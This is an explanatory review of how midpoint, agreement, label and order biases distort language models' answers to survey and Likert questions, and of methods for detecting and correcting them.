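# Midpoint and agreement biases in language models' answers to rating-scale questions

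## Rating scales, response styles and how a model is made to answer

Midpoint bias and agreement bias are tendencies to choose the middle of a rating scale, or its "agree" side, regardless of the question's content. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied these tendencies in people since the first half of the twentieth century. They now also matter for large language models, programs that continue a text by computing how probable each possible next word is, because researchers give these models questionnaires meant for people and interpret the answers as opinions, values or personality. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) write in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that these interpretations matter for judging how usable a model is in everyday conversation, whether it leans toward risky choices, and whether it can stand in for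 human participants in research.

A model's answers to rating-scale questions show its positions only if they depend on the content of the questions. A model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to forty statements about politics may have a moderate position on each, or it may pick the middle of any scale regardless of the statement. Telling these cases apart requires methods from psychological testing and a careful definition of what counts as a model's answer.

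### Items, keying and scale scores

A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement or question that the respondent answers on an ordered scale, typically from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). In *Survey Research* (1999), the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick contrasts rating scales, whose options form a continuum, with categorical questions, such as whether unemployment or inflation is the country's most important problem.

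One odd word can sway the answer to a single item, so questionnaires measure each trait with several items and average the answers. They can mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. Meyer and colleagues take their example from the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain personality inventory of 300 items, in which "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one.

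The researcher first recodes the reverse-keyed answers so that a higher number always means more of the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, the recoded answer is 6 minus the original, so 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and 3 stays 3. On a scale with midpoint *m*, an answer *x* becomes 2*m* − *x*, which leaves only the midpoint unchanged. The scale score is the mean of all the answers after recoding.

A balanced scale has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. The neuroticism items of the IPIP-NEO-300 are nearly balanced, with 33 forward and 27 reverse. Many other instruments have few or no reverse-keyed items, and Meyer and colleagues complain that researchers applied them to language models without much thought about keying.

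### Response styles in people

A response style is a tendency to use a scale in a certain way regardless of the item's content. Samuel Messick, in the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, traces the idea to papers that the psychologist Lee Cronbach published in the 1940s and in 1950. In 1946, Cronbach used the term "response set" for a habit or passing disposition that makes a person answer an item differently than they would answer the same content in another form. Messick keeps the word "style" for tendencies that last and also appear in other tests, though later usage is looser. Most of the experiments on language models use some version of the test that Cronbach's definition implies, which is to keep the content fixed, change the form and see whether the answer changes.

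The best documented response style is acquiescence, the tendency to agree or say yes regardless of content. Its opposite is nay-saying. Krosnick puts the average effect in people at about 10%, based on several kinds of comparison. In ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question offered both sides. Answers to contradictory statements, such as enjoying and not enjoying socializing, should have a strong negative correlation, but the average across more than 40 studies was only −0.22. The 10% is therefore a rough gap between percentages of respondents, not the share of people who agree with everything.

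It is less clear why people acquiesce. Many psychologists attribute it to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference, in which respondents who see the researcher as a social superior endorse what the researcher seems to believe. Krosnick finds the evidence for deference evenly split, with half of the studies finding more acquiescence among people of lower status. He favours an explanation based on effort. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgment from what they recall, and chooses the option that matches it. A respondent who lacks the ability or motivation to do all this cuts the steps short and settles for an acceptable answer, which Krosnick calls satisficing. People tend to look for reasons to agree before they look for reasons to disagree, so someone who stops early answers "agree". Consistent with this explanation, acquiescence is more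 common when questions are hard, when respondents are tired, and among people with more limited cognitive skills. Contrary to it, people who care less about the topic do not acquiesce more.

Satisficing can produce three different patterns in rating-scale data. Respondents who would rather not work out a position may agree with the statement or choose the neutral point as a "safe" answer. In the extreme case, Krosnick notes, they may pick at random.

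Central tendency bias is the tendency to choose the middle category or those next to it. It is easy to confuse with a mean score in the middle of the scale, which can occur even if nobody chooses the middle category. Survey researchers often credit the bias to the psychologist Harry Hollingworth, whose 1910 article *Central Tendency of Judgment* reappears as a chapter of Hollingworth (1913), *Experimental Studies in Judgment*. His experiments tested judgments of size rather than opinions. Students looked at a grey cardboard square for five seconds, waited five more, and then tried to pick the square of the same size from thirty on the wall. In one experiment, each series used five sizes, and the series moved gradually from small squares to large ones. On average, the students judged the 7 cm square 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest in its series and 0.31 cm too large when it was the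 smallest. They also tended to overestimate squares in general, which complicates the numbers, but their judgments clearly drifted toward the centre of the current series.

Hollingworth attributed the drift to adaptation, in which observers get used to the middle of the range they are working with and pull each new judgment toward it. In his earlier work on arm movements, the effect faded as the time between judgments grew, and sizes judged apart from any series showed no large constant error. This effect differs from ticking "neither agree nor disagree" in a survey. It is also a poor explanation for the answers of a language model that receives every item in a fresh conversation, since there is no earlier series for it to adapt to.

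Messick lists more ordinary explanations for the survey version. Respondents may want to avoid revealing a position, they may find the choice difficult or dull, or they may understand the labels differently, so that one person's "indifferent" covers what another would call "like". Differences in how people understand the labels also contribute to extreme responding, the tendency to choose the endpoints of the scale. People differ reliably in how often they do this, and on attitude scales the tendency depends little on what the items are about. It may come from a desire for certainty or from self-confidence.

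It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which do not get tired in the middle of a questionnaire or defer to an interviewer's social class. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had another reason to expect acquiescence, because models learn from text that people wrote and small changes of wording easily sway their output. That is a reason to look for the bias, but it does not establish which direction a model's bias will take, or whether a human-like pattern would have the same causes as it does in people.

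### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model receives a text that ends with a question and a list of options, and it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Researchers can turn these probabilities into an answer on the scale in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

One way to get a model's answer is to read the option probabilities directly. The researcher labels each option with, for example, a number or a letter, and takes the raw score, or logit, that the model computes for each label. If *z*ₖ is the logit of option *k*, its share is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all the labels. This gives a complete set of option probabilities from a single pass through the model, but it ignores every response outside the list. If the model would most likely have begun with a disclaimer, the labels might hold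 only a small fraction of the total probability, and the division scales that fraction up to 100%. The method requires access to the logits, which open-weight models always allow. Meyer and colleagues used it to check their main results. In one variant, they gave the model the recorded answers of each of 1,507 real participants and read its probabilities for that person's next item.

Another way is to have the model write its answer and to ask the same question many times. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put each version of each question to each model 25 times and counted the labels it returned. Their prompt ended with the instruction "You must pick one of the answer options. Only answer with the label." Without the demand to pick an option, the models rarely returned a valid label. Even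 with it, smaller models added other text around the label, so the researchers had to extract it. They chose a text-matching rule, which was right on all of a hand-checked sample, over language models, which were right on between 77% and 97.5% of it. With 25 answers per question version, a share near one half has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

Braun also sampled replies, but took only one per prompt and relied on the number of questions, about 38,000 variants for each model. The replies were easy to parse, since 92.4% of those to questions with two named options consisted only of one option, sometimes with a full stop. Percentages from a design like this show how often a model says yes across many different questions, but don't directly show how consistently it would repeat any one answer.

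Constrained generation removes the parsing problem by blocking every token that could not lead to a valid answer, so the model has to produce one of the listed options. Meyer and colleagues ran their open models this way, with each item in a fresh chat, and always took the most probable valid output. Each model therefore gives exactly one answer per item, and the results don't distinguish a model that assigns option 4 a probability of 51% from one that assigns it 99%.

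Researchers can also let a model answer in free text and have a person or a second model classify its stance. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the classifier adds its own errors. Unconstrained answers can differ substantially from forced ones, and a model's most probable first token can misrepresent its full reply. Rupprecht and colleagues cite earlier experiments for both points, but they chose forced answers because they needed valid labels to count.

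### What a model's answer distribution describes

Logits and repeated sampling both give a distribution of answers to each item, perhaps 60% "agree" and 40% "disagree". Studies often compare this distribution with survey results, but the model's 60% describes how one system responds to one prompt. When 60% of the public agrees with a statement, the figure describes many people, most of whom would give much the same answer tomorrow. A person who agrees with one item is also more likely to agree with certain others, and researchers can break the sample down by age or region. If researchers send each item to a model in a fresh request, the seventh draw on one question has no connection with the seventh draw on the next, so the two can't be treated as one respondent's answers.

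The spread also depends on the temperature, a number the experimenter chooses. Sampling software divides the logits by it before turning them into probabilities. A model that splits 60 to 40 between two answers at a temperature of 1 splits roughly 69 to 31 at 0.5 and 55 to 45 at 2, and as the temperature approaches zero it gives the same answer every time. Human populations have no such setting, so a match between a model's spread and the public's proves little on its own.

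To approximate a sample of respondents, researchers use persona prompting, in which they instruct the model to answer as a person with a described profile and vary the profile. Averages from such simulations can come close to public opinion on political topics, but Rupprecht and colleagues cite several studies in which the answers varied less than those of real people, a pattern known as range restriction. Meyer and colleagues instead treat each of 56 models in its default state as a single respondent. This lets them analyse differences between respondents, although they concede that it is unclear what should count as an individual when the respondent is a model.

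### Four respondents on a balanced scale

A scale that measures trust in other people might have four items, each answered from 1 to 5. Two are forward-keyed: "Most people can be trusted" and "People usually try to be fair." Two are reverse-keyed: "Most people would cheat me if they could" and "Strangers are usually after something." The table shows how four respondents would score.

| Respondent | Answers (two forward, two reverse) | After recoding | Score on all four items | Score on the forward items only |
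|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Always answers 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers at random | any option, equally often | 3 on average for each item | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Trusts people strongly | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

A respondent who always answers 4 agrees both that most people can be trusted and that most people would cheat. On the full scale, these answers cancel out and the score is 3. The forward-keyed items alone would give a score of 4, which looks like trust, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give 2, which looks like distrust. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is 4 − 2*p*. On the neuroticism items of the IPIP-NEO-300, where 27 of 60 are reversed, that comes to 3.1. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item in the inventory.

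The random respondent corresponds to the uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability. Its average score is 3, but with four items the score from a single run through the questionnaire has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so scores of 2.25 or 3.75 are unremarkable. With 60 items the standard deviation falls to about 0.18, so random answers can look like a stable, moderate personality.

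Someone who answers 5 to everything also scores 3, as does someone with definite but mixed views, who thinks that people are mostly fair but that strangers are usually after something. A person with no leaning either way answers 3, 3, 3, 3, just like the respondent who marks the middle of every scale out of habit.

Balancing the scale therefore solves only part of the problem. It keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for an attitude, but any constant answer then averages to 3 after recoding, which is not evidence of a moderate view. Explaining a neutral score requires information that the score leaves out. Comparing the forward and reverse means identifies a respondent who always answers 4, and Meyer and colleagues base their equations for trait and bias on that comparison. Shuffling the options shows whether a model was choosing a label or a position in the list. Averaging over the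 different orders gives an adjusted response, whose entropy measures how close it is to the uniform baseline. A habit of answering 3 is harder to detect because recoding leaves a 3 unchanged. To detect it, the experimenter has to remove or move the middle option and see how the answers change.

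## The census questionnaire: answers that become nearly uniform after reordering

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023; NeurIPS 2024), gave a census questionnaire to 43 models, shuffled the answer options and averaged the results. Every model's averaged answers were closer to an even split between the options than to the answers of the US population. Averaging can turn a regular habit into an even split, so the study doesn't establish that the models' answers were noise.

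### Questions about a person who does not exist

The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every year. The questions were on topics such as sex, age, race, schooling, health insurance, disability, military service, commuting and income. The researchers kept most of the official wording, but reduced race to nine options and grouped numerical answers such as age and income into ranges. For comparison, they had answers from about 3.2 million people.

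The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Some, such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3, were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Others, including GPT-4, were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions or match human preferences.

Each prompt contained the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers used the probability the model assigned to each letter as the probability of that option. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so for its models they estimated the probability of any missing letter. They also instructed GPT-4 to respond with a single letter, because otherwise the top five contained no option letter for most questions.

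Unlike the Likert items in attitude surveys, nearly all of these items are factual, and most have unordered categories, so they offer no midpoint to prefer or statement to agree with. The prompt includes a question about "this person's" sex but doesn't describe a person, and a model has no sex or income of its own to report, so at best it can guess. A good guesser who knew the US population would split about evenly on sex, but would almost always answer "no" when asked whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months. The study therefore tests whether a model's default answers follow known population frequencies, and it provides little direct evidence about attitudes. Its method applies to any multiple-choice question, though, and the researchers later used it on opinion surveys too.

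### Answers in the original order

The researchers first kept the options in the official order and measured how widely each model spread its answers. For a question with *K* options and probabilities *p*ₖ, the normalized entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*.

It is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. With two options, a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

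The entropy of people's answers varies by question. It is close to 1 for sex and much lower for recent births. The base models' entropy changed little from question to question and depended mostly on the model, growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Larger models often came close to the uniform baseline even before any shuffling. The small variation across questions suggests that something other than the question produces the entropy, and the researchers suspected the option letters.

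To test this, they put the options in every possible order while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that "male" was sometimes A and sometimes B. Their measure of A-bias is

A-bias = *P*(A) − 1/*K*,

where *P*(A) is the probability of the letter A, averaged over all the orders. A model that ignores the letters gives A an average probability of 1/*K*, whatever it thinks of the options, and so has an A-bias of zero. The paper describes the measure as an absolute deviation, but the formula keeps the sign. With two options it runs from −0.5 for a model that never picks A to +0.5 for one that always does.

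All 43 models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give nearly all the probability to one letter. Instruction tuning didn't noticeably reduce the bias. Reversing the official order of the options for sex makes GPT-2 seem to represent a different population, in which women are heavily over-represented.

In this test A always came first, so the preference could have been for the letter (label bias) or for the first position (order bias). To separate the two, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a follow-up with GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models. They shuffled letters and positions independently and collected 3,000 answer distributions per question. Both biases were statistically significant on most questions, but label bias was more common. Order bias declined more clearly with model size, while label bias remained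 widespread at all sizes.

The researchers guessed that models tend to choose "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts even more sentences, small models tended to choose "I". They then tried letters of more similar frequency, such as "R", "S", "N" and "L". Label bias was significant on somewhat fewer questions, but order bias grew, so neutral labels alone don't solve the problem.

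### Answers averaged over all orders

To calculate the adjusted response, the researchers averaged each answer's probability over different orders of the options. They used every possible order for questions with up to six options, and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, they used at most 50 orders because of the cost.

After this adjustment, the base models' normalized entropy was about 1 on nearly every question and no longer varied with model size. This supports the researchers' suspicion that the earlier differences between base models came mainly from label and order biases. The instruction-tuned models varied much more from question to question, but their entropy was still generally higher than that of the census answers. Where their answers departed from an even split, they were not consistently closer to the population's answers.

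To measure the distance between a model and a population, the study used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *R*ₖ is the model's adjusted probability for option *k* and *C*ₖ is the share of people who chose it, the divergence is

KL(*R* ‖ *C*) = Σ *R*ₖ log(*R*ₖ / *C*ₖ).

The measure is zero when the two distributions match and grows quickly when a model gives high probability to answers that few people choose. The researchers averaged it over the 25 questions and compared each model with the whole US population, each of the 50 states and the uniform baseline. Every model was closest to the uniform baseline. Among the largest models, instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human populations, but it was nearer to the census than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

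For the models with public weights, the researchers repeated the experiment with eight other prompts, and the results barely changed. Some of these prompts mentioned the census or addressed the model as a US resident, and others imitated a chat or an interview.

In a further test, they had each model fill in the whole questionnaire, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, and then trained a classifier to distinguish these records from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without the adjustment. This test is harder than predicting one missing answer from a real person's other answers, which GPT-3 had done fairly well in earlier work by Argyle and colleagues.

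### Why some groups seem better represented

Researchers had already used this kind of comparison to study whose views a model represents. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were most aligned with people who were moderate, had lower incomes or were Protestant or Catholic, and represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. These differences could arise because some groups wrote more of the training text, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that follows arithmetically if the model's answers are uniform.

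For a uniform model, the divergence from a group becomes −(1/*K*) Σ log(*K* *C*ₖ), which depends only on the group's answers and the number of options. The model therefore seems most "aligned" with whichever group is most evenly split. With two options and logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.03 for a group that splits 60/40 and 0.74 for a group that splits 90/10. It is also 0.74 for a group with the opposite opinion, 10/90.

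Because the models' adjusted answers were only approximately uniform, the researchers had to check whether apparent alignment rose with the entropy of a group's answers. It did, roughly linearly, across the census subgroups. They found the same on about 1,500 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with 60 US demographic groups, and on about 2,300 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, with 60 national populations. They left OpenAI's models out of these reruns because of the cost. In the American panel, the moderate, lower-income, Protestant and Catholic groups had the most even answers in their categories, while the widowed and the over-65s had the least even.

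Santurkar and colleagues had also found that training on human feedback moved models toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups. In the reanalysis, three instruction-tuned models broke the entropy pattern before adjustment: Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that, after adjustment, every model's alignment with a group tracked the entropy of that group's answers, and that the shift toward liberal groups could be an artifact of label and order bias.

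This explanation depends on the model's answers being spread out. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option should match human answers less well the more people disagree. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports this pattern for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which failed to match a larger number of subgroups on questions where human answers had higher entropy. That comparison is across questions rather than groups, so it doesn't directly contradict the census study.

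Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *SimBench*, which compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 20 datasets of human answers. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning improved the match to their answers by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit vanished when the normalized entropy of the human answers reached about 0.8, and above that the tuned versions did worse. The base models' answers were taken from token probabilities, while the tuned models stated percentages, which may account for part of the gap. Still, not every model's answers are closer to those of divided groups.

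### What an even average can hide

A model that always picks A answers a question about sex with "male" when that option comes first and "female" when "female" comes first. Its answers have an entropy of 0 in each order, but averaging over both orders gives a 50/50 split, with an entropy of 1. With *K* options, each answer is labeled A in one *K*th of the orders, so the average is exactly uniform. More generally, the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies, so adjusting for order by averaging can produce a spread that no single prompt produced.

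In the unadjusted results, the smallest models put nearly all their probability on one letter, so most of their adjusted entropy must come from averaging across answer orders. Many of the larger base models already spread their probability almost evenly in the original order. Both groups have an entropy of about 1 after adjustment, but only these larger models come close to answering uniformly at random, as the word "noise" suggests.

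A model can also have a real preference when its average answers are almost even. The table compares four imaginary models on a question with two answers, X and Y. The third model picks whichever answer is labelled A 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it chooses by content, and then it favours X by 90% to 10%.

| Imaginary model | Probability of X when X is A | Probability of X when X is B | Average | Entropy of the average |
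|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Even in both orders | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Mostly A, partly a 90% preference for X | 98% | 18% | 58% | 0.98 |
| Mild preference for X, no habit | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0.98 |

If X is labeled A, the third model chooses it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If X is labeled B, the model can choose it only through the content part, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The average is 0.58, which has an entropy of 0.98 and would be hard to distinguish from 1 on a plot. Entropy changes little near its maximum, so even a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97.

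The average discards the difference between the two orders, which is needed to separate the habit from the preference. In this example, the habit adds 0.8 to the probability of X in the first order and nothing in the second, so subtracting 0.18 from 0.98 gives the weight of the habit, 0.8. The remaining weight is 0.2, and dividing 0.18 by 0.2 gives the original preference of 90%. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which applies a model called Jev to political science replications, notes that asking each pair in both orders identifies the position effect, which asking in a single order cannot do.

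In the same example, comparing the adjusted answer with human groups is misleading. Measured by KL divergence to base 2, the adjusted answer of 58% is 0.02 away from a group that splits evenly and 0.50 away from a group in which 90% choose X. The model would seem to represent the evenly split group, even though the part of it that responds to content agrees exactly with the 90% group. Using only the model's most probable answer would be even worse, because the model picks A in both orders and so looks the same as the first model in the table.

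### How far the preference can be recovered

Recovering exactly 90% requires assuming that each answer is a weighted sum of a label habit and a content preference, that the weight and the preference are the same in both orders, and that the habit always picks A. If the habit sometimes picks B, there are three unknowns (the habit's weight, its split between A and B, and the content preference) but only two observed numbers. In this example, only preferences between 90% and 100% fit those numbers, but the range can be much wider when the biases are weaker. *Stance Drift* (2026) mentions such identifiability problems as a reason why position bias is hard to remove.

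A different assumption about the habit gives a different answer. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, treat a letter preference as an amount added to the logarithm of an option's score, which multiplies its odds. Under this assumption, the odds of X in the example are 49 to 1 when it is A and about 0.22 to 1 when it is B. Their geometric mean is about 3.3 to 1, or 77%, and the label A multiplies the odds by roughly 15.

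The same two observations give a preference for X of 58% with plain averaging, 77% if the habit multiplies odds and 90% if it adds probability. With two options, the average shows the correct direction of the preference under either assumption but understates its strength. To choose between 77% and 90%, a researcher would need evidence about how the bias works inside the model, which the averaged census results don't provide.

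A model's order bias may also vary between sets of questions. In *JEV versus LLMs*, reversing the order of the statements changed Jev's choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Jev favored the statement listed second by about 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study, but had almost no overall lean in the other. A correction estimated on one set of questions could therefore be wrong for another.

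The census models' adjusted answers could reflect real indifference, a habit of choosing certain labels regardless of content, or a label habit that masks a modest preference, so none of this shows that the models had hidden views about the person in the question. Publishing the average for each order, along with the overall entropy, would narrow the possibilities considerably.

### Reversing an ordered scale

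On a Likert item, the same correction can produce a neutral score. Suppose a model always picks the last option. It answers 5 when the scale runs from 1 to 5 and 1 when the researcher reverses the list, so the mean is 3 even though the model never chose 3. The problem is still visible in the distribution, because half of the answers are at each end and the normalized entropy is only 0.43. Averaging over all 120 orders of the five options would hide it, since each option comes last equally often and the result is uniform.

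The effect is gradual when the habit is only partial. If a model picks the last option with weight *w* and otherwise follows a content preference with mean *μ*, averaging the scale and its reversal gives

mean = 3 + (1 − *w*)(*μ* − 3).

A content mean of 4.5 becomes 3.75 when the habit gets half the weight. The correction removes the bias toward one end of the scale, but it also pulls the score toward the middle, and a reader could easily mistake this for moderation.

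Shifts of this size do occur. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale moved the mean answers of systems built on Phi-3-mini, a small open model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In every subgroup, the answers leaned toward the options that came later in the list. The study then used each order for half of the sampled answers. This balances the direction of the bias, but if the bias works as in the formula, it also makes the groups' answers look more moderate than the content part of the model alone would.

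Reversing the list also leaves the middle option in place so, like recoding, it can't expose a habit of choosing the middle.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The newest models in the census study date from 2024, and a limited search found no rerun of its questionnaire on models from 2025 or 2026. It is unknown whether a current model's answers would still be closer to the uniform baseline than to the census on most of the 25 questions. Later experiments test parts of the result on other questions.

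The closest study is *Emulate or Estimate?* by Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026). They used 59 four-option questions on economics from the American Trends Panel to compare three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained counterparts, which have had further training such as instruction tuning. To avoid bias from the options' labels and order, they let the models answer in free text, as in an interview, and had another model assign each reply to an option. That model agreed with a human expert fairly well, but not perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66).

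The two measures of error were total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal, and Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale it has to move. The base models beat the uniform baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation distance. They often placed their answers near the right part of the scale without getting the shares of the individual options right. Pure noise is unlikely to produce this pattern, though free text and newer models could each explain part of the difference from the census study.

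The post-trained models failed in the opposite way, giving answers that were far from evenly spread. Their average total variation distance from the human answers was between 0.37 and 0.46, compared with 0.27 for the uniform baseline, so an even split would have estimated public opinion better. Grief-Albert and colleagues attribute the failure to mode collapse, with the models giving similar replies even at a sampling temperature of 1.5.

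Models do better when the prompt specifies which population to predict. Hu and colleagues scored 45 models on a scale where the uniform baseline gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. These scores measure how well a model predicts people's answers, not how it answers when the prompt specifies no population.

A model can predict survey answers better than an even split on average but do worse on some questions. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, asked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, to predict the answers to six two-option Pew questions. Its average error was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for guessing 50% every time. Jev was much closer on medical debt, political division and the workplace abilities of men and women. Guessing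 50% was closer on retirement accounts, the future of public education and parenting.

Label and order biases also persist in many recent open models, although most of the evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks of this kind. They moved each option through every position and counted a "flip" whenever the chosen content changed. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close. Opinion questions may well produce many such near-ties, so a model that is stable on a knowledge test may not be stable on a survey.

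They also compared two corrections. PriDe estimates a model's general preference for each letter from a small sample of reordered questions and divides it out of the remaining answers. This made the answers that changed less concentrated on the favoured letters, but almost as many still changed with the order. The other correction multiplies an option's probabilities from one order and its reversal. It eliminated about a third of the changes, though partly by making the model consistently choose a wrong answer. Combining a correction of the first kind with the second worked best. Without correction, moving all the correct answers to a different letter changed accuracy by as much as 16.7 percentage points, and the best combination reduced this to 4.6. Nobody can check whether a stable answer to a survey question is right, so a reduction in changes is weaker evidence of improvement there.

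On knowledge questions, reordering the options changes far fewer of the largest models' answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. High accuracy may hide a bias in such tests, because a preference for certain letters has little effect when a model can identify the correct answer. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

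Results are more mixed for questions without a correct answer. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects on four-option opinion questions in all of the small open models it tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomized the order of options in policy scenarios. On one set of 6,705 two-option answers, Claude picked the second option 54.7% of the time, while Gemini was almost exactly even. On another two-option set, Claude had no detectable preference for either position. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order and label effects in six models, but the order of a yes/no question shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by as much as 23 percentage points.

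Researchers who use commercial models often receive only the text of an answer, so they can't subtract a model's letter preference from its answer probabilities. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy in that situation, because neither telling a model about the shuffling nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. Researchers can still compare orders if they sample each one many times and keep the results separate. If they keep only the pooled answers, they can't distinguish a model that always picks A from one that answers at random.

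## Questions reworded to invite agreement: do models say yes or no?

Shuffling the answer options can't remove a habit of saying "yes", because "yes" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list. To detect the habit, researchers reword the question so that "yes" expresses a different view, and check whether the answers change accordingly. They did this in two linked experiments. In the first, they found changes in both directions, and from the second, they concluded that models lean toward "no" in English. However, the counts from the second experiment also support the opposite conclusion, because four of its five models often answered "yes" both when asked whether they agreed with a statement and when asked whether they disagreed with it.

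### Survey questions with a suggested answer

For the first experiment, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) modified opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel in ways known to change people's answers. It also added misspelled versions, which people answer in much the same way as the originals. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions, 176 of which test acquiescence.

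In these 176 pairs, the original question offers two views, such as whether the United States has become more united or more divided since before the coronavirus outbreak. The reworded question suggests the first view, by asking "wouldn't you agree" that the country is more united, and offers the answers "yes" and "no". The researchers put each version to nine models 50 times, at a temperature of 1, and had them answer with a letter. The suggested view is option A both times, so the measure of acquiescence is

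Δ = share choosing A after rewording − share choosing A before,

averaged over the questions. A model that always picks A gets a change of zero, however strong its preference for the letter. The paper defines the measure with counts, but some of its published averages exceed 50, the number of answers per question, so they are presumably percentage points. The closest human figure is the 14% gap that Krosnick reports between one-sided and two-sided questions.

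The table gives the changes in percentage points. Changes in parentheses were not significantly different from zero in a t-test at the 5% level. The last column comes from a separate set of questions about the middle of the scale.

| Model | Option A after the suggestion | Option A after three kinds of misspelling | Mild options when the middle is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | −3.9, −4.5, −4.8 | (+1.1) |
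| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −6.8, −5.8, −9.3 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +7.3 | (−2.4), (−3.1), (−3.3) | +12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | (+1.1) | −7.8, −12.0, −5.5 | +20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | (+1.9) | −9.2, −11.5, −5.3 | +21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +11.1 | (+2.3), (−5.3), (+4.0) | +26.5 |
| Solar | +18.5 | (−0.1), (+2.6), (+0.6) | +17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5 | −11.7, −28.7, −19.1 | +25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +6.5 | (+2.6), −11.8, (−2.8) | (+2.0) |

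Six models chose the suggested view significantly more often after the rewording. Llama 2 13B chose it 12 points less often, although the 7B version chose it slightly more often. Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that the models generally don't behave like human respondents, since none matched the known human pattern on all five biases in the study.

The misspellings replace a letter, swap two letters or scramble the inside of a word, so they can't suggest an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose A 5.5 points more often after the suggestion, but 12 to 29 points less often after misspellings. Because the model is so sensitive to spelling, the 5.5-point shift is weak evidence of acquiescence. The evidence is stronger for the three models with 70 billion parameters (Llama 2 70B, its chat version and Solar, which other developers made from Llama 2 70B). Misspellings didn't significantly change their answers,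 but the suggestion moved them by 7, 11 and 19 points.

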